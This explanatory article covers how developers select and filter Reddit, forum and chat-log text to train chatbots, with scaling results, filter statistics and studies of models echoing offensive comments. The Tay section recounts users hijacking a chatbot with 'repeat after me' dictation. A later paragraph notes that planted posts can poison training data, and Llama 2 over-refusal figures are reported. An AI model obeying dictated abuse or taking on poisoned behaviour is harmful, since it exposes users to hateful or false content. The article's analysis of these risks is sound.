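# Choosing and filtering user-generated content to train conversational agents

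## How conversational agents learn from what people post

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is a language model built to hold a dialogue with people. It learns language from existing text, a good part of which is user-generated content: posts, comments, answers and chats that members of the public wrote on online platforms. In this content, people explain things to each other, but they also joke, misinform and insult each other. Developers therefore have to curate it by deciding which content to use in training, how often and in what form.

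Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, teaches the model to imitate a huge body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an agent, using example replies and records of which replies people preferred. User-generated content can enter at any stage, but outsiders often cannot tell how much was used. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), noted that many prominent developers either keep their data methods secret or describe them without giving reasons. Most of the detailed knowledge comes from open projects such as Olmo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

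### Predicting the next word

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If the model gave probability p to the word the writer used, its penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this word would have received a higher probability, and repeats the process for trillions of words.

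Training a model to predict text does not label any of the text as true or polite. As the model gets better at prediction, it can learn something about repairs from repair manuals and how quarrels go from reading them.

Volume matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues reproduce a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to experiments in 2022:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the average penalty on text the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. Discarding half the text raises the last term by about a fifth, which explains why developers are reluctant to discard anything in bulk. The formula has no term for what the text contains, so it cannot be used to predict whether a smaller, better collection would make up for the discarded text.

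### What the different sources teach

Short public posts, like those on X, mostly teach a model tone. They are full of slang, irony and first reactions to the news. Many respond to a picture or an event that the text does not include, so the training data lacks the context for the comment.

Threaded forums add turn-taking, because each reply is attached to the message it answers. The usual example is Reddit, which hosts hundreds of thousands of forums called subreddits. *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (2019) describes a method for splitting Reddit threads into messages paired with suitable responses. The comments from 2015 to 2018 alone numbered about 3.7 billion, in 256 million threads.

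A dataset can also lose the thread structure of conversations. For *Dolma*, an open pretraining dataset of three trillion tokens, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) tried three layouts for Reddit: whole threads, partial threads arranged as dialogues, and each message as a separate document. Small models trained on the separate messages scored best, so the team chose that layout. They suspected that the artificial formatting of the combined versions had lowered the scores. But the tests covered areas such as common sense and science questions, not dialogue, so they don't show what an agent loses when it sees replies without the messages they answer.

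Question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow contain many facts and explanations. They also record how people judged the answers, since readers vote on them and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. Private chats between friends or colleagues are probably the writing closest to ordinary conversation, because people take short turns and constantly clear up misunderstandings. But only the participants and the platform have copies, so open collections seldom include them.

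Logs of chats with agents show what people want from a machine and how they ask for it. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes the two collections that researchers use most. WildChat holds a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, all from users who opted in. LMSYS-Chat-1M is about the same size and covers 25 models and up to 210,000 IP addresses. Because a machine wrote one side of each conversation, the logs may not reliably show how people talk with one another.

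Volunteers can also write dialogues specifically for training. More than 13,000 of them contributed to OpenAssistant Conversations, a project of the German non-profit LAION, in 35 languages. They knew what their text would be used for, which people commenting on forums rarely do. They were also unrepresentative of the general population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that 89.1% identified as male and that the median age was 26.

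### Curation as four acts

Curation consists of choosing sources, removing some of what they contain, weighting what is left, and rewriting or labelling it.

Developers' choice of sources depends partly on what they can access. In autumn 2026, Reddit announced that it would close its RSS feeds, which let programs follow new posts, on November 13 and end the remaining public access to its data interface in March 2027. *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026) quotes the notices, in which Reddit blames large-scale scraping for the end of the feeds. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Reddit is also moving to a site for logged-in users but keeping the homepage open to everyone.

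The public contributes more to training data than the share of forum text suggests. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that Reddit made up 2.9% of one version of the Dolma dataset, while Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made up 74.6%. But large web crawls themselves lean towards wikis, blogs and other platforms that users fill, as Ziems and colleagues point out. Many developers also inherit their choices of data and filters from earlier teams. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a recent training mix of about 450 billion tokens, some 80% of it web text, whose makers combined four public datasets and relied on the filters already applied to them.

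By filtering, most people mean removing text. Soldaini and colleagues dropped Reddit comments shorter than 500 characters and opening posts shorter than 400. They also dropped comments with fewer than three votes (upvotes minus downvotes), anything its writer had deleted or a moderator had removed, and everything from a list of 26,123 subreddits that were banned or largely sexual. In a further step, they used toxicity classifiers, which are models that score how abusive a text is.

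Weighting changes how often a model is trained on a text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by topic and, within each topic, by the score of a quality classifier, a model that rates how closely a text resembles examples chosen as good. They discarded the lowest 40% and repeated the best pages up to seven times. In trials on small models, this worked better than keeping only the top 50%, 30%, 10% or 5%. They also adjusted the share of each topic by training many tiny models on different mixes to find the mix that would do best on tests of question answering, mathematics and code. The chosen mix heavily favoured science and software. Conversation that consoles or amuses does little to raise scores on such tests, even if it might improve an agent's manners.

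Rewriting changes the posts most. Ettinger and colleagues took posts and comments from academically relevant subreddits and had another language model, GPT-4o mini, turn them into multiple-choice questions. In a trial where these questions replaced half of the web pages in the training data, the model's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, rose from 55.6 to 58.8, while its score on school mathematics problems fell from 22.4 to 21.2. With labelling, the developer leaves the text as it is and attaches a note, such as a toxicity score, that the model can learn to take into account.

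### One thread, stage by stage

An invented example helps compare the stages. A tenant posts a 430-character message on a home-repair forum, saying that the bathroom radiator is hot at the bottom and cold at the top and asking whether it needs replacing. The post gets five replies.

| Reply | Length in characters | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation: air has collected at the top, and here is how to let it out with a radiator key | 640 | 212 |
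| A fuller answer, posted late: the same remedy, plus how to restore the boiler pressure afterwards | 700 | 2 |
| A joke about wearing a hat in the bath | 60 | 41 |
| An insult: the tenant is too stupid to live alone | 70 | −8 |
| The tenant's thanks: it worked | 25 | 6 |

**Pretraining.** If pretraining includes the whole thread, the model becomes very slightly better at predicting "air" after "cold at the top" and abuse after a plea for help. A single thread has almost no effect, and habits like these come from millions of threads. The 212 votes have no effect at this stage. The explanation influences the model more than the insult only because it is nine times as long and so supplies more words to predict.

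Under the Dolma rules, the question and the explanation pass the length and vote tests. The rules remove the fuller answer because it is one vote short. They also remove the joke, the insult and the thanks for being too short, so the insult is excluded without anyone having judged it abusive. A long, popular insult would have passed both tests, and whether it was kept would have depended on the toxicity classifier. The two remaining messages become separate documents, so the training data doesn't show that one answers the other.

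**Continual pretraining** gives an already trained model more practice at predicting the next word, usually on a narrower selection of text. Ettinger and colleagues call their version midtraining; it used 100 billion tokens, after up to 5.9 trillion in pretraining. If a developer used the whole home-repair forum at this stage, the model would learn the regulars' banter as well as their plumbing knowledge. If the developer instead turned the thread into a multiple-choice question on why a radiator stays cold at the top, the model would learn the fact without the regulars' way of talking.

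**Example replies.** Next, developers train the model on requests paired with replies worth imitating. The training typically counts only the words of the reply, so the model learns to answer questions. After pretraining alone, it might well follow the tenant's question with a second question, as forum pages often do. The model learns to answer helpfully and in a friendly tone when the question is paired with the explanation, but it would learn the reverse just as directly from the insult. Developers can also get such pairs from sources other than forums. Ziems and colleagues describe sets that people wrote from scratch, sets converted from existing tests, and a growing number that other models generated.

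**Preference data.** A preference record holds two replies to the same message and notes which one people liked better. Many datasets assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reply a hidden score r and sets the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B at

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices, and pushes the agent towards replies that score high. The four replies to the question, not counting the tenant's own thanks, make six pairs. If votes decide the winners, the explanation beats the insult, as it should, but the joke also beats the fuller answer, by 41 to 2. The insult is now useful as an example of what to avoid, but a developer who deleted it before pretraining has no such pair to use. In practice, many of these judgements come from small groups of paid annotators. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University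 used 28 for one well-known set.

**Learning from users after release.** Users' replies to a released agent are also user-generated content, and they can show what its answers lack. For example, a tenant might follow the agent's explanation and write back that the boiler has now lost pressure, which points to information that a fuller answer would have included. Messages like this are common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that 26.51% of the user messages in WildChat repeated a request with some correction or clarification, while 1.25% expressed praise. Shopping agents can also learn from what customers do. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) combines clicks and purchases, which show whether a conversation succeeded, with what customers wrote, which may show why.

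Using what people post to improve an agent is difficult. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that training on the content of users' corrections improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Users may also teach an agent the wrong thing on purpose. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew from Twitter within a day in 2016.

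### The dispute

People who work on these systems disagree about how to handle a thread like the tenant's. Some would train on it largely as it stands, including the insult, because people talk that way and a model should learn from it. Others would first remove the abuse, and perhaps the joke. A third group would defer to the forum, relying on its members' votes and its moderators' rules. Still others think the first question is who gets to choose. In their view, the tenant and the people who replied wrote the text, so people like them should have a say in whether and how it is used for training.

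These positions rest partly on values, and evidence will not settle that part. But their holders also disagree about four matters of fact:

- whether abusive or trivial text makes the finished agent worse, once post-training has done its work;
- whether votes and moderation show what an agent should say, or only what a particular forum enjoyed on a particular day;
- whose speech the filters remove, since a rule or classifier aimed at insults may also catch dialect, or people talking about their own lives;
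- whether curation makes agents alike, if many developers prefer the same sources and borrow each other's filters.

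## The case for training on open text with little filtering

Supporters of training on whole threads, insults included, distinguish between the purposes of pretraining and post-training. They think a model should learn how people write, at their worst as well as their best, in pretraining, and that the developer should teach it how to behave in post-training. They disagree about how little to filter. Most would still remove some text, such as pages full of personal data, and researchers have tried training with no filter only on a small scale.

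### What filters cost

A carefully filtered dataset leaves out many of the ways people write, including abbreviations, misspellings and teasing. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) point out in *DialoGPT* that a message has a wider range of possible replies than a sentence has possible translations. Training a model only on careful prose exposes it to little of that range.

Training on varied text seems to help, though the evidence is mostly about what models know. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently curated text. Leaving out Common Crawl, which made up over a quarter of one dataset, lowered the average score on question-answering tests by 4.8%. Leaving out the same dataset's social sources, just over 1% of its text, raised the average by 0.4% but lowered scores on common-sense questions by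 3.5%. These tests don't measure how leaving out social text affects a model's ability to converse.

An agent also has to recognise abuse so that it can avoid joining in, help a moderator, or understand a user who pastes in a cruel message and asks how to respond. Longpre and colleagues filtered their data with the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on people's ratings of forum comments. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxic text. Training on data without the *least* toxic documents gave the best results at identifying it. Every model had further training on the recognition task before the test, so a lack of training on that task can't explain the gap.

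Filters also remove harmless text, and because abuse is rare, even a small error rate can make them remove more harmless documents than abusive ones. Suppose that 2 documents in 1,000 are abusive, and that a classifier catches both but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will remove about ten harmless documents along with the two abusive ones. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) calls the over-censoring of informative text a major challenge, yet its pipeline scores each text in two ways and uses whichever score rates it less safe, in order to miss as little unsafe text as possible. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that blocklists of websites and keywords, which are cruder but among the most common tools, can also exclude a large amount of data by accident. Filters may also make more mistakes on dialects and on what minorities write about themselves.

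None of this proves that filtering does more harm than good. When Longpre and colleagues used a quality classifier to discard the lowest-scoring 9% of one dataset, question answering improved by 2.5% on average. Quality filtering also improved toxicity recognition. At that model size, the benefits of filtering outweighed the loss of text.

Supporters of open text expect this to change as models grow. In *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on seventy years of AI research, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit computing power work best in the end, by a large margin. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system because it helps on the computers they have, but much more powerful ones soon become available. A filter is built-in knowledge of this kind, because someone has decided in advance which text is worth learning from. If Sutton's lesson applies to data, filters should help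 small models and hold back large ones.

### DialoGPT and Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft trained DialoGPT on 147 million Reddit exchanges from 2005 to 2017, containing 1.8 billion words. Judges compared its replies with those that people had actually posted. They found the medium-sized model's reply more relevant in 45% of cases and the human one in 47%. In another version, the model produced 16 candidate replies, and a second model picked the one from which it could best predict the original message, which penalises bland answers. The judges preferred these replies to the human ones by 48% to 43%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the human replies were erratic or relied on memes the judges didn't know. One judge complained that a popular Reddit meme didn't sound human. So people may not want a model to imitate real conversation closely, even if it needs to train on it.

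DialoGPT's training data was filtered. The team removed replies that matched a large blocklist of offensive phrases and left out many subreddits that were likely to be offensive. They also removed the blandest replies, about 1% of the data. The model still occasionally produced toxic replies, so they released it without the code that generates text, which users had to write themselves. They also warned that it might agree with unethical or biased statements.

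Supporters of filtering can argue from this history that the blocklist was too weak. But no blocklist would catch a reply such as "yes, exactly", which contains no offensive word and can still endorse something vile. Supporters of open text can add that DialoGPT had only the first half of their method, because nobody had trained it in how to behave.

Meta followed the method more fully four years later. In *Llama 2* (2023), it said it had excluded certain sites with a lot of personal information and done no other filtering. It limited filtering to make the model useful for more tasks, including detecting hate speech, and to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups from the data. It also said that a model trained on less filtered data needed fewer examples in safety training, but it gave no figures. Researchers later tested this claim with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for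 abuse.

Meta estimated that about 0.2% of the English documents were toxic. It used a classifier to score each line and averaged the scores, so a long forum page with one vicious reply would probably have counted as non-toxic. The figure may therefore be too low for user-generated content.

On ToxiGen, a test of hateful language about different groups, the largest pretrained Llama 2 model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the largest Llama 1 model. Meta suspected that light filtering of the training data was one reason the pretrained Llama 2 models did not beat others on toxicity, and told developers to add safety training before deploying them.

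For its chat version, Meta started with a few thousand examples of safe answers and then switched to preference data. In one experiment it kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples and gradually added up to 100,000 on safety. Meta's own scoring models rated the answers much safer and just as helpful on average. But the more safety data Meta added, the more often the model refused harmless requests. Such refusals were rare in ordinary use, at about 0.05%, but much more common on a set of 210 harmless requests that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as asking for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Blocklists also reject harmless text, so moving safety work from filtering to post-training doesn't eliminate this kind of mistake.

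Both companies now filter their training data. Microsoft's report on the model MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) describes safety and privacy filters for the entire collection and further filters for web pages, including a blacklist and a quality model. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) lists forums, question-and-answer sites and social networks among the sources. In post-training, the company also used Copilot assistant conversations from users who had not opted out, after removing sensitive content.

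Meta also now trains on data from its own users, which it didn't do for Llama 2. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the newer model Muse Spark lists public posts from Facebook and Instagram and people's interactions with the model. The data went through "cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings", though the summary doesn't specify what the filters remove. Elsewhere Meta describes data filtering as the first of its safety protections. It also has a commercial reason to curate. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta lists better data curation among the changes that let Muse Spark match an earlier model with less than a tenth of the computing.

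### An experiment without filters

The strongest evidence for Sutton's prediction came in May 2026. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked which dataset would produce the best model if computing cost nothing. They defined the value of a dataset D as

L*(D) = the minimum, over M and T, of loss(D, M, T)

where M is the number of parameters, T is the amount of training, and the loss is the average penalty for predictions on unseen text. In practice, they kept increasing the size of the model and the length of training until the improvement levelled off or they ran out of computing power.

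Their version of Common Crawl has 240 trillion tokens, far too many for a university laboratory. They therefore drew random samples, or pools, of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them, often repeating the same text many times. On the smallest pool, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions, two of which follow the recipes of the public datasets RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline.

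| Filter | What it removes | Share of pool kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | Documents that a classifier does not rate as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Documents with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Documents with fewer than two uses of common words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Everything above, plus whatever fails other similar rules | 13% |
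| DCLM-Baseline | As RefinedWeb, plus duplicates and pages that a quality classifier scores low | 2.1% |

The unfiltered pool gave worse results than all five filtered versions when models were trained with little compute, but better results than all five with the most compute. Model size mattered as much as the length of training. At 15 million parameters, the pool showed no sign of overtaking the first four filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 passes through the text. From 330 million parameters upwards, it overtook all five, and larger models reached that point sooner. Scores on three sets of easy test questions were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

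The result is more impressive because the team measured loss on the kinds of text that filters favour: cleaned web pages, educational pages and machine-written educational texts. Even the text that the English filter had removed eventually helped models predict English. That filter had removed more than 70% of the pool, presumably in large part because the text was in other languages.

The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, arguably too few to train anything well. Mohri and colleagues repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of equally filtered text, and training on the unfiltered pool still gave better results.

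They then added two kinds of junk to the pool. One was random strings from an invented vocabulary of 10,000 words, and the other was extra web pages with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the pool. Both hurt the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, the gap for the random strings was closing, and the shuffled pages helped. After about 11 billion tokens of training, every mixture with shuffled pages except the largest beat the clean pool. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so a large enough model can learn that they belong together. The benefit disappeared for the first word of a document, where there is no earlier text to show whether the page is shuffled.

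Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to handle bad text separately from good. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that has to learn several distinct tasks. If the model's capacity is smaller than the number of tasks, the tasks interfere and the error rises. Once it has enough capacity, the only remaining error comes from unavoidable noise.

Finally, they estimated how much computation it would take for training on the whole of Common Crawl to beat training on its filtered version. They used only the RefinedWeb filter and varied the size of the pool. For a model of one billion parameters, unfiltered text outperformed filtered text after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, three passes at 2 billion tokens and ten at 10 billion. They extended the trend to 240 trillion tokens in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter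 and the other assuming four passes through the data. Both estimates came to about 10^30 arithmetic operations. They put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10^26, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030.

### From prediction to conduct

That estimate is a very long extrapolation, since the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the largest pool in the experiments. The usual approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, 10^30 operations would be enough to train a model of about 17 trillion parameters for roughly 40 passes over the entire crawl, or one of about 170 trillion parameters for four passes.

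Microsoft trained two models with 23 billion active parameters, one on a mix of text rich in science and the other on a mix rich in code. The science mix had done better on a science test in small trials, but in the large models the code mix overtook it on the same test about halfway through training. Microsoft suspects the cause was two high-quality but repetitive sources, which made up 11.8% of the science mix and 0.3% of the code mix. This fits the idea that narrow, carefully chosen text loses its advantage as models grow. It also shows that rankings from small models can reverse in larger ones. That is a reason for caution about the estimate of 10^30, which assumes the trend will hold at a scale nobody has tried.

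Unfiltered data is valuable when text is scarce, but for now the largest developers aren't short of text and have little reason to use the pages they filtered out. After filtering, Microsoft had 8.1 trillion tokens of general web text and used only 4.5 trillion.

The larger difficulty is that Mohri and colleagues measured loss, which falls when a model correctly predicts an insult wherever people tend to post insults. None of the five filters uses a toxicity classifier, and the models had no post-training. The experiments therefore show that large models can learn from messy text, but not how an agent trained on it would treat the tenant.

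Their own theory even gives some support to filtering for conduct. In a second simplified model, the gain from a filter is

gain = −log(p + (1 − p) × w/c)

where p is the proportion of relevant training examples that give the right continuation, w is the fraction of wrong examples that the filter keeps, and c is the fraction of right ones that it keeps. The filter helps whenever it keeps a larger fraction of the right examples than of the wrong ones, and it can help only a little if p is already close to 1. For facts, p does seem to be high. When the team had a language model check web pages against exam questions in astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it.

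Manners are different, because an insult is an accurate record of what someone wrote but still the wrong thing for an agent to write. On a hostile forum, replies the agent shouldn't imitate could outnumber acceptable ones, and then even a mediocre filter would improve the pretrained model's replies. Sutton's lesson is about which methods perform best, so it doesn't settle this question either. A developer may remove insults simply because they don't want the agent to use them.

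Supporters would answer that if post-training determines conduct, pretraining should be judged by how much the model learns about language and people. Prediction loss is a reasonable measure of that knowledge. A pretrained model that can predict insults can also learn to recognise them.

Developers could loosen their filters as their budgets grow, without waiting for 10^30 operations, because the need for filtering falls gradually. When the body of text is small, the unfiltered version can work better even with the amount of computation developers can afford today. The one-billion-parameter model trained on ten passes through 10 billion tokens used about 6 × 10^20 operations, roughly a millionth of a frontier run. A developer working in a language with little online text might already do better without filtering, but would probably start from an existing model, which Mohri and colleagues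 didn't test.

Supporters can also argue that mistakes in post-training are easier to fix than mistakes in filtering. A developer who regrets a post-training rule can change it and repeat that stage, while restoring deleted text means pretraining again. But a developer who fails to delete harmful text also has to pretrain again to undo the mistake. Longpre and colleagues concluded that choices about pretraining data have effects that later fine-tuning can't easily erase, and they saw this even in models that had received plenty of further training for the task.

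## The case for filtering open text before training

Supporters of filtering want developers to keep abusive and worthless text away from a model, because anything it learns to predict may appear in a reply to a user. Their best-known example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft launched on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and took offline just after midnight.

### Tay

Microsoft called Tay an experiment in "conversational understanding". AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) reports that the company aimed it at young adults and made it chat like a teenage girl. People could talk to Tay on Twitter and other messaging platforms or send it photos for comment. According to its profile, it got smarter as people talked to it.

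Users soon had Microsoft's chatbot Tay posting racist and sexist messages. Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* that Tay denied the Holocaust and used offensive terms for a prominent female game developer. Microsoft first explained that some replies reflected the kinds of conversation people were having with Tay. In a later statement, quoted in Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, the company blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

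Nobody outside Microsoft could tell how much of its offensive output Tay had learned. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) describes a search through Tay's more than 96,000 tweets. Many of the worst came from users who typed "repeat after me" and dictated the text. Others were not dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler. Within 15 hours, Tay had called feminism a cancer and had also said it loved feminism.

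If a chatbot repeats whatever a user dictates, cleaner training data won't help, and the developer has to check what the chatbot posts. Tay's unprompted remarks are better evidence for filtering, since it must have learned them from somewhere. But Microsoft had said that it built Tay from public data that it had already "cleaned, and filtered". The Verge suspected that the filtering stopped once Tay went live. Tay is therefore stronger evidence for filtering what users write to a chatbot after its release than for filtering the text a developer collects beforehand.

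### Imitating agreement

Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *Just Say No*, a study of how people and models respond to offensive comments on Reddit. They collected 2,000 threads from 2019, half from Reddit as a whole and half from subreddits known for abuse. Offensive comments are rare in a random sample, so for half of the threads they used a classifier to find ones that ended with an offensive comment. They then had DialoGPT and GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model from 2020, each write a reply to every thread. Five crowd workers judged each thread, and a comment counted as offensive, or as agreeing with an earlier comment, if at least two of them thought so.

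People agreed with the comment in 42% of their replies to offensive comments, compared with 13% of their replies to safe ones. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. The crowd workers often disagreed about who agreed with whom, but their combined labels closely matched those of a careful annotator on a sample of 40 threads. In an automatic analysis of 5 million threads, people were also about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments as with safe ones.

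Baheti and colleagues suspect that Reddit users who dislike an offensive comment mostly ignore it, so most replies come from people who like it. A model trained on such threads can therefore learn that people usually welcome offensive comments, even if most readers were appalled and said nothing.

DialoGPT's developers seem to have reduced its swearing by applying a blocklist to its training data. Profanity appeared in 3% of its offensive replies, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of those by Reddit users. DialoGPT also gave fewer offensive replies than GPT-3 (179 out of 2,000, compared with 389), but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this to the blocklist.

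Baheti and colleagues tested DialoGPT on 500 threads that all ended with an offensive comment. A classifier rated 29.6% of its replies offensive, compared with 29.8% of Reddit users' replies on a separate set of 500 offensive threads. DialoGPT had learned to be about as hostile as the Reddit users it imitated, though it used cleaner language.

These models are old and had little of the post-training that agents now receive, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often a current agent would agree with an insult. They do show that a model can learn a pattern of behaviour that no single comment contains, which makes the pattern hard to filter out. The team's best classifier for spotting agreement did poorly even when it only had to compare a comment with its direct reply.

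### Planted text and lasting habits

Anyone can post on an open platform, including people who want to influence a model. Small amounts of planted text can alter a model's behaviour, even when the rest of the training data is ordinary. Developers who train on unfiltered posts are trusting strangers who may know their posts will be used for training.

Filters give only partial protection. They can catch spam and abuse, and removing duplicates makes it less effective to post the same message thousands of times. But filters may miss a planted post that is false but polite and original, because it looks much like any other post.

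Supporters also argue that habits learned in pretraining are hard to remove later. Facebook's chatbot Blender, which Baheti and colleagues also tested, was pretrained on 1.5 billion Reddit threads and then trained further on about 5,000 polite conversations between crowd workers. Two annotators judged 13.6% of its replies to 250 offensive threads to be offensive, about half of DialoGPT's 26.0%. But Blender agreed with the offensive comment in 26.0% of cases, compared with 21.2% for DialoGPT. It tended to open with phrases such as "I know right?"

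The team then tried to improve DialoGPT by training it further on Reddit replies that their classifiers had rated both safe and neutral (taking no side). Offensive replies fell from 26.0% to 18.4% and agreement from 21.2% to 17.2%. When they selected replies only for being safe, automatic scoring showed fewer offensive replies but *more* agreement, up from 13.8% to 18.4%. Polite conversation often includes friendly agreement, and the model probably learned to agree with insults too.

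Filtering also can't supply replies that people never wrote. A good agent would sometimes object to an insult, but clear disagreement was scarce in the Reddit data. In 5 million threads, the classifiers identified with high confidence only about 10,000 replies that disagreed with the previous comment, and the team left these out of training. The true number may be higher, since the classifiers were bad at recognising disagreement. Even so, a developer who wants an agent to object will probably have to write examples for post-training.

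Blender's results are consistent with the argument that early habits last, but they don't prove it. Baheti and colleagues only added training to models that had already learned from Reddit, and did not compare them with a model trained on clean data from the start. Five thousand conversations of added training are also very few compared with 1.5 billion Reddit threads. Developers now use far more post-training, which may remove more of what a model learned earlier.

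### From source lists to classifiers

Developers usually run the cheapest filters first, so that the expensive ones have less text to process.

A **source list** excludes text based on where it appeared. OpenAI (2025) describes this as its first filter, which leaves out websites that gather personal data and those known for spam, illegal content or harmful material. On a social platform, the list can name individual accounts or forums, as the Dolma team's list of banned and sexual subreddits did. Looking up an address or a name takes very little computation. But the list also removes kind replies on excluded forums and misses vicious ones on permitted forums, such as one about home repair. Somebody also has to update the list as forums open, close and change character.

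A **blocklist** filter removes any document that contains a listed word, or more listed words than the developer allows. Entries can also be phrases, or patterns that cover several spellings of one word. The list that Baheti and colleagues used to count profanity has 378 entries. Anyone can read such a list and see why a post was removed, which is harder with a classifier. But the filter can't distinguish a slur aimed at someone from a complaint about having been called it, and audits have found that real blocklists remove a lot of harmless text. In the radiator thread, the insult about the tenant being too stupid to live alone would pass any list that lacked the word "stupid", but adding the word would also remove posts by people who feel stupid for asking.

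**Rules on length and repetition** limit how many characters or words a text can have and what share of its lines or phrases can occur more than once. A program removes any text outside these limits. If the limit for repeated lines were 30%, for instance, the program would remove a page on which the same advertisement filled 40 lines out of 100. Such rules work well for removing spam, menus and pages stuffed with search terms.

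These filters suit conversation less well. In the offensive threads that Baheti and colleagues used for testing, Reddit users' replies averaged about 13 words, or perhaps 70 characters, so the Dolma team's minimum length would remove most of them.

Developers can also remove duplicates by using a program to compute a short code, called a hash, from each document. Exact copies produce the same hash, so the program can keep one copy without comparing every pair of documents. Near-copies, such as the same spam with a different name in it, need looser methods. Hashes also help developers recognise known illegal files, because they can check a file against a list of hashes without keeping the illegal files themselves.

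A **toxicity classifier** can take account of the whole sentence. People first label examples as offensive or acceptable, and a training program adjusts the classifier until its scores fit their labels. The classifier then gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. Its scores can't be much better than the labels, and people disagree about what counts as offensive. In the Reddit study, pairs of crowd workers agreed about 83% of the time. That figure looks high partly because most comments were clearly harmless.

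Baheti and colleagues trained several classifiers on these labels and compared their F1 scores. This score combines precision, the share of flagged comments that really are offensive, with recall, the share of offensive comments that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a scale where 1 is perfect, a classifier that examined each comment alone scored 0.61, and one built on DialoGPT that examined the whole thread scored 0.69. Extra training examples raised the DialoGPT classifier's score to 0.71. The gap between the two classifiers was widest on opening comments, which have no context, so DialoGPT's earlier training on Reddit probably helped more than seeing the whole thread did.

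The best classifier did much worse on replies that DialoGPT had written, with an F1 score of 0.49. Many of those replies were incoherent, which probably made them harder to judge. Developers who filter chat logs should still check their classifiers on both the user's messages and the model's.

A **quality classifier** learns from two collections of text, one that the developer considers good and one of ordinary web pages, so the choice of the good collection largely determines which text scores well. Slang and small talk will score badly if that collection consists of encyclopaedia articles. Some developers use popular forum posts instead, which favours whatever the forum's voters liked.

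Both kinds of classifier produce scores, so the developer must choose a **threshold** at which to remove a text. Baheti and colleagues chose thresholds at which at least 75% of the labels their classifiers assigned were correct, and ignored the less certain cases. This suited them because they needed clean examples and had millions of threads to choose from. A developer who wants to keep abuse out would accept more mistakes to catch more of it. With quality scores, developers often remove a fixed share of the text regardless of how good the collection is, as Olmo 3's developers did.

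### What a filter removes by mistake

Suppose a developer has a million posts, of which 2% are abusive, and a toxicity classifier that catches 90% of the abusive posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of the 20,000 abusive posts, the filter removes 18,000. Of the 980,000 harmless ones, it removes 49,000. In all, it removes 67,000 posts, 73% of which are harmless.

In general, if b is the proportion of posts that are abusive, r the proportion of these that the filter catches and f the proportion of harmless posts that it wrongly flags, then

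harmless share of what the filter removes = (1 − b) × f / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The developer can lower this share by raising the threshold so that the filter flags fewer posts, or by using the filter only where abuse is common. The table compares the first case with invented figures for both alternatives, again with a million posts each.

| Case | Abusive posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Harmless share of removals | Abuse among posts kept |
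|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% abusive; catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 2% abusive; higher threshold, catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% | 14,000 | 9,800 | 41% | 0.6% |
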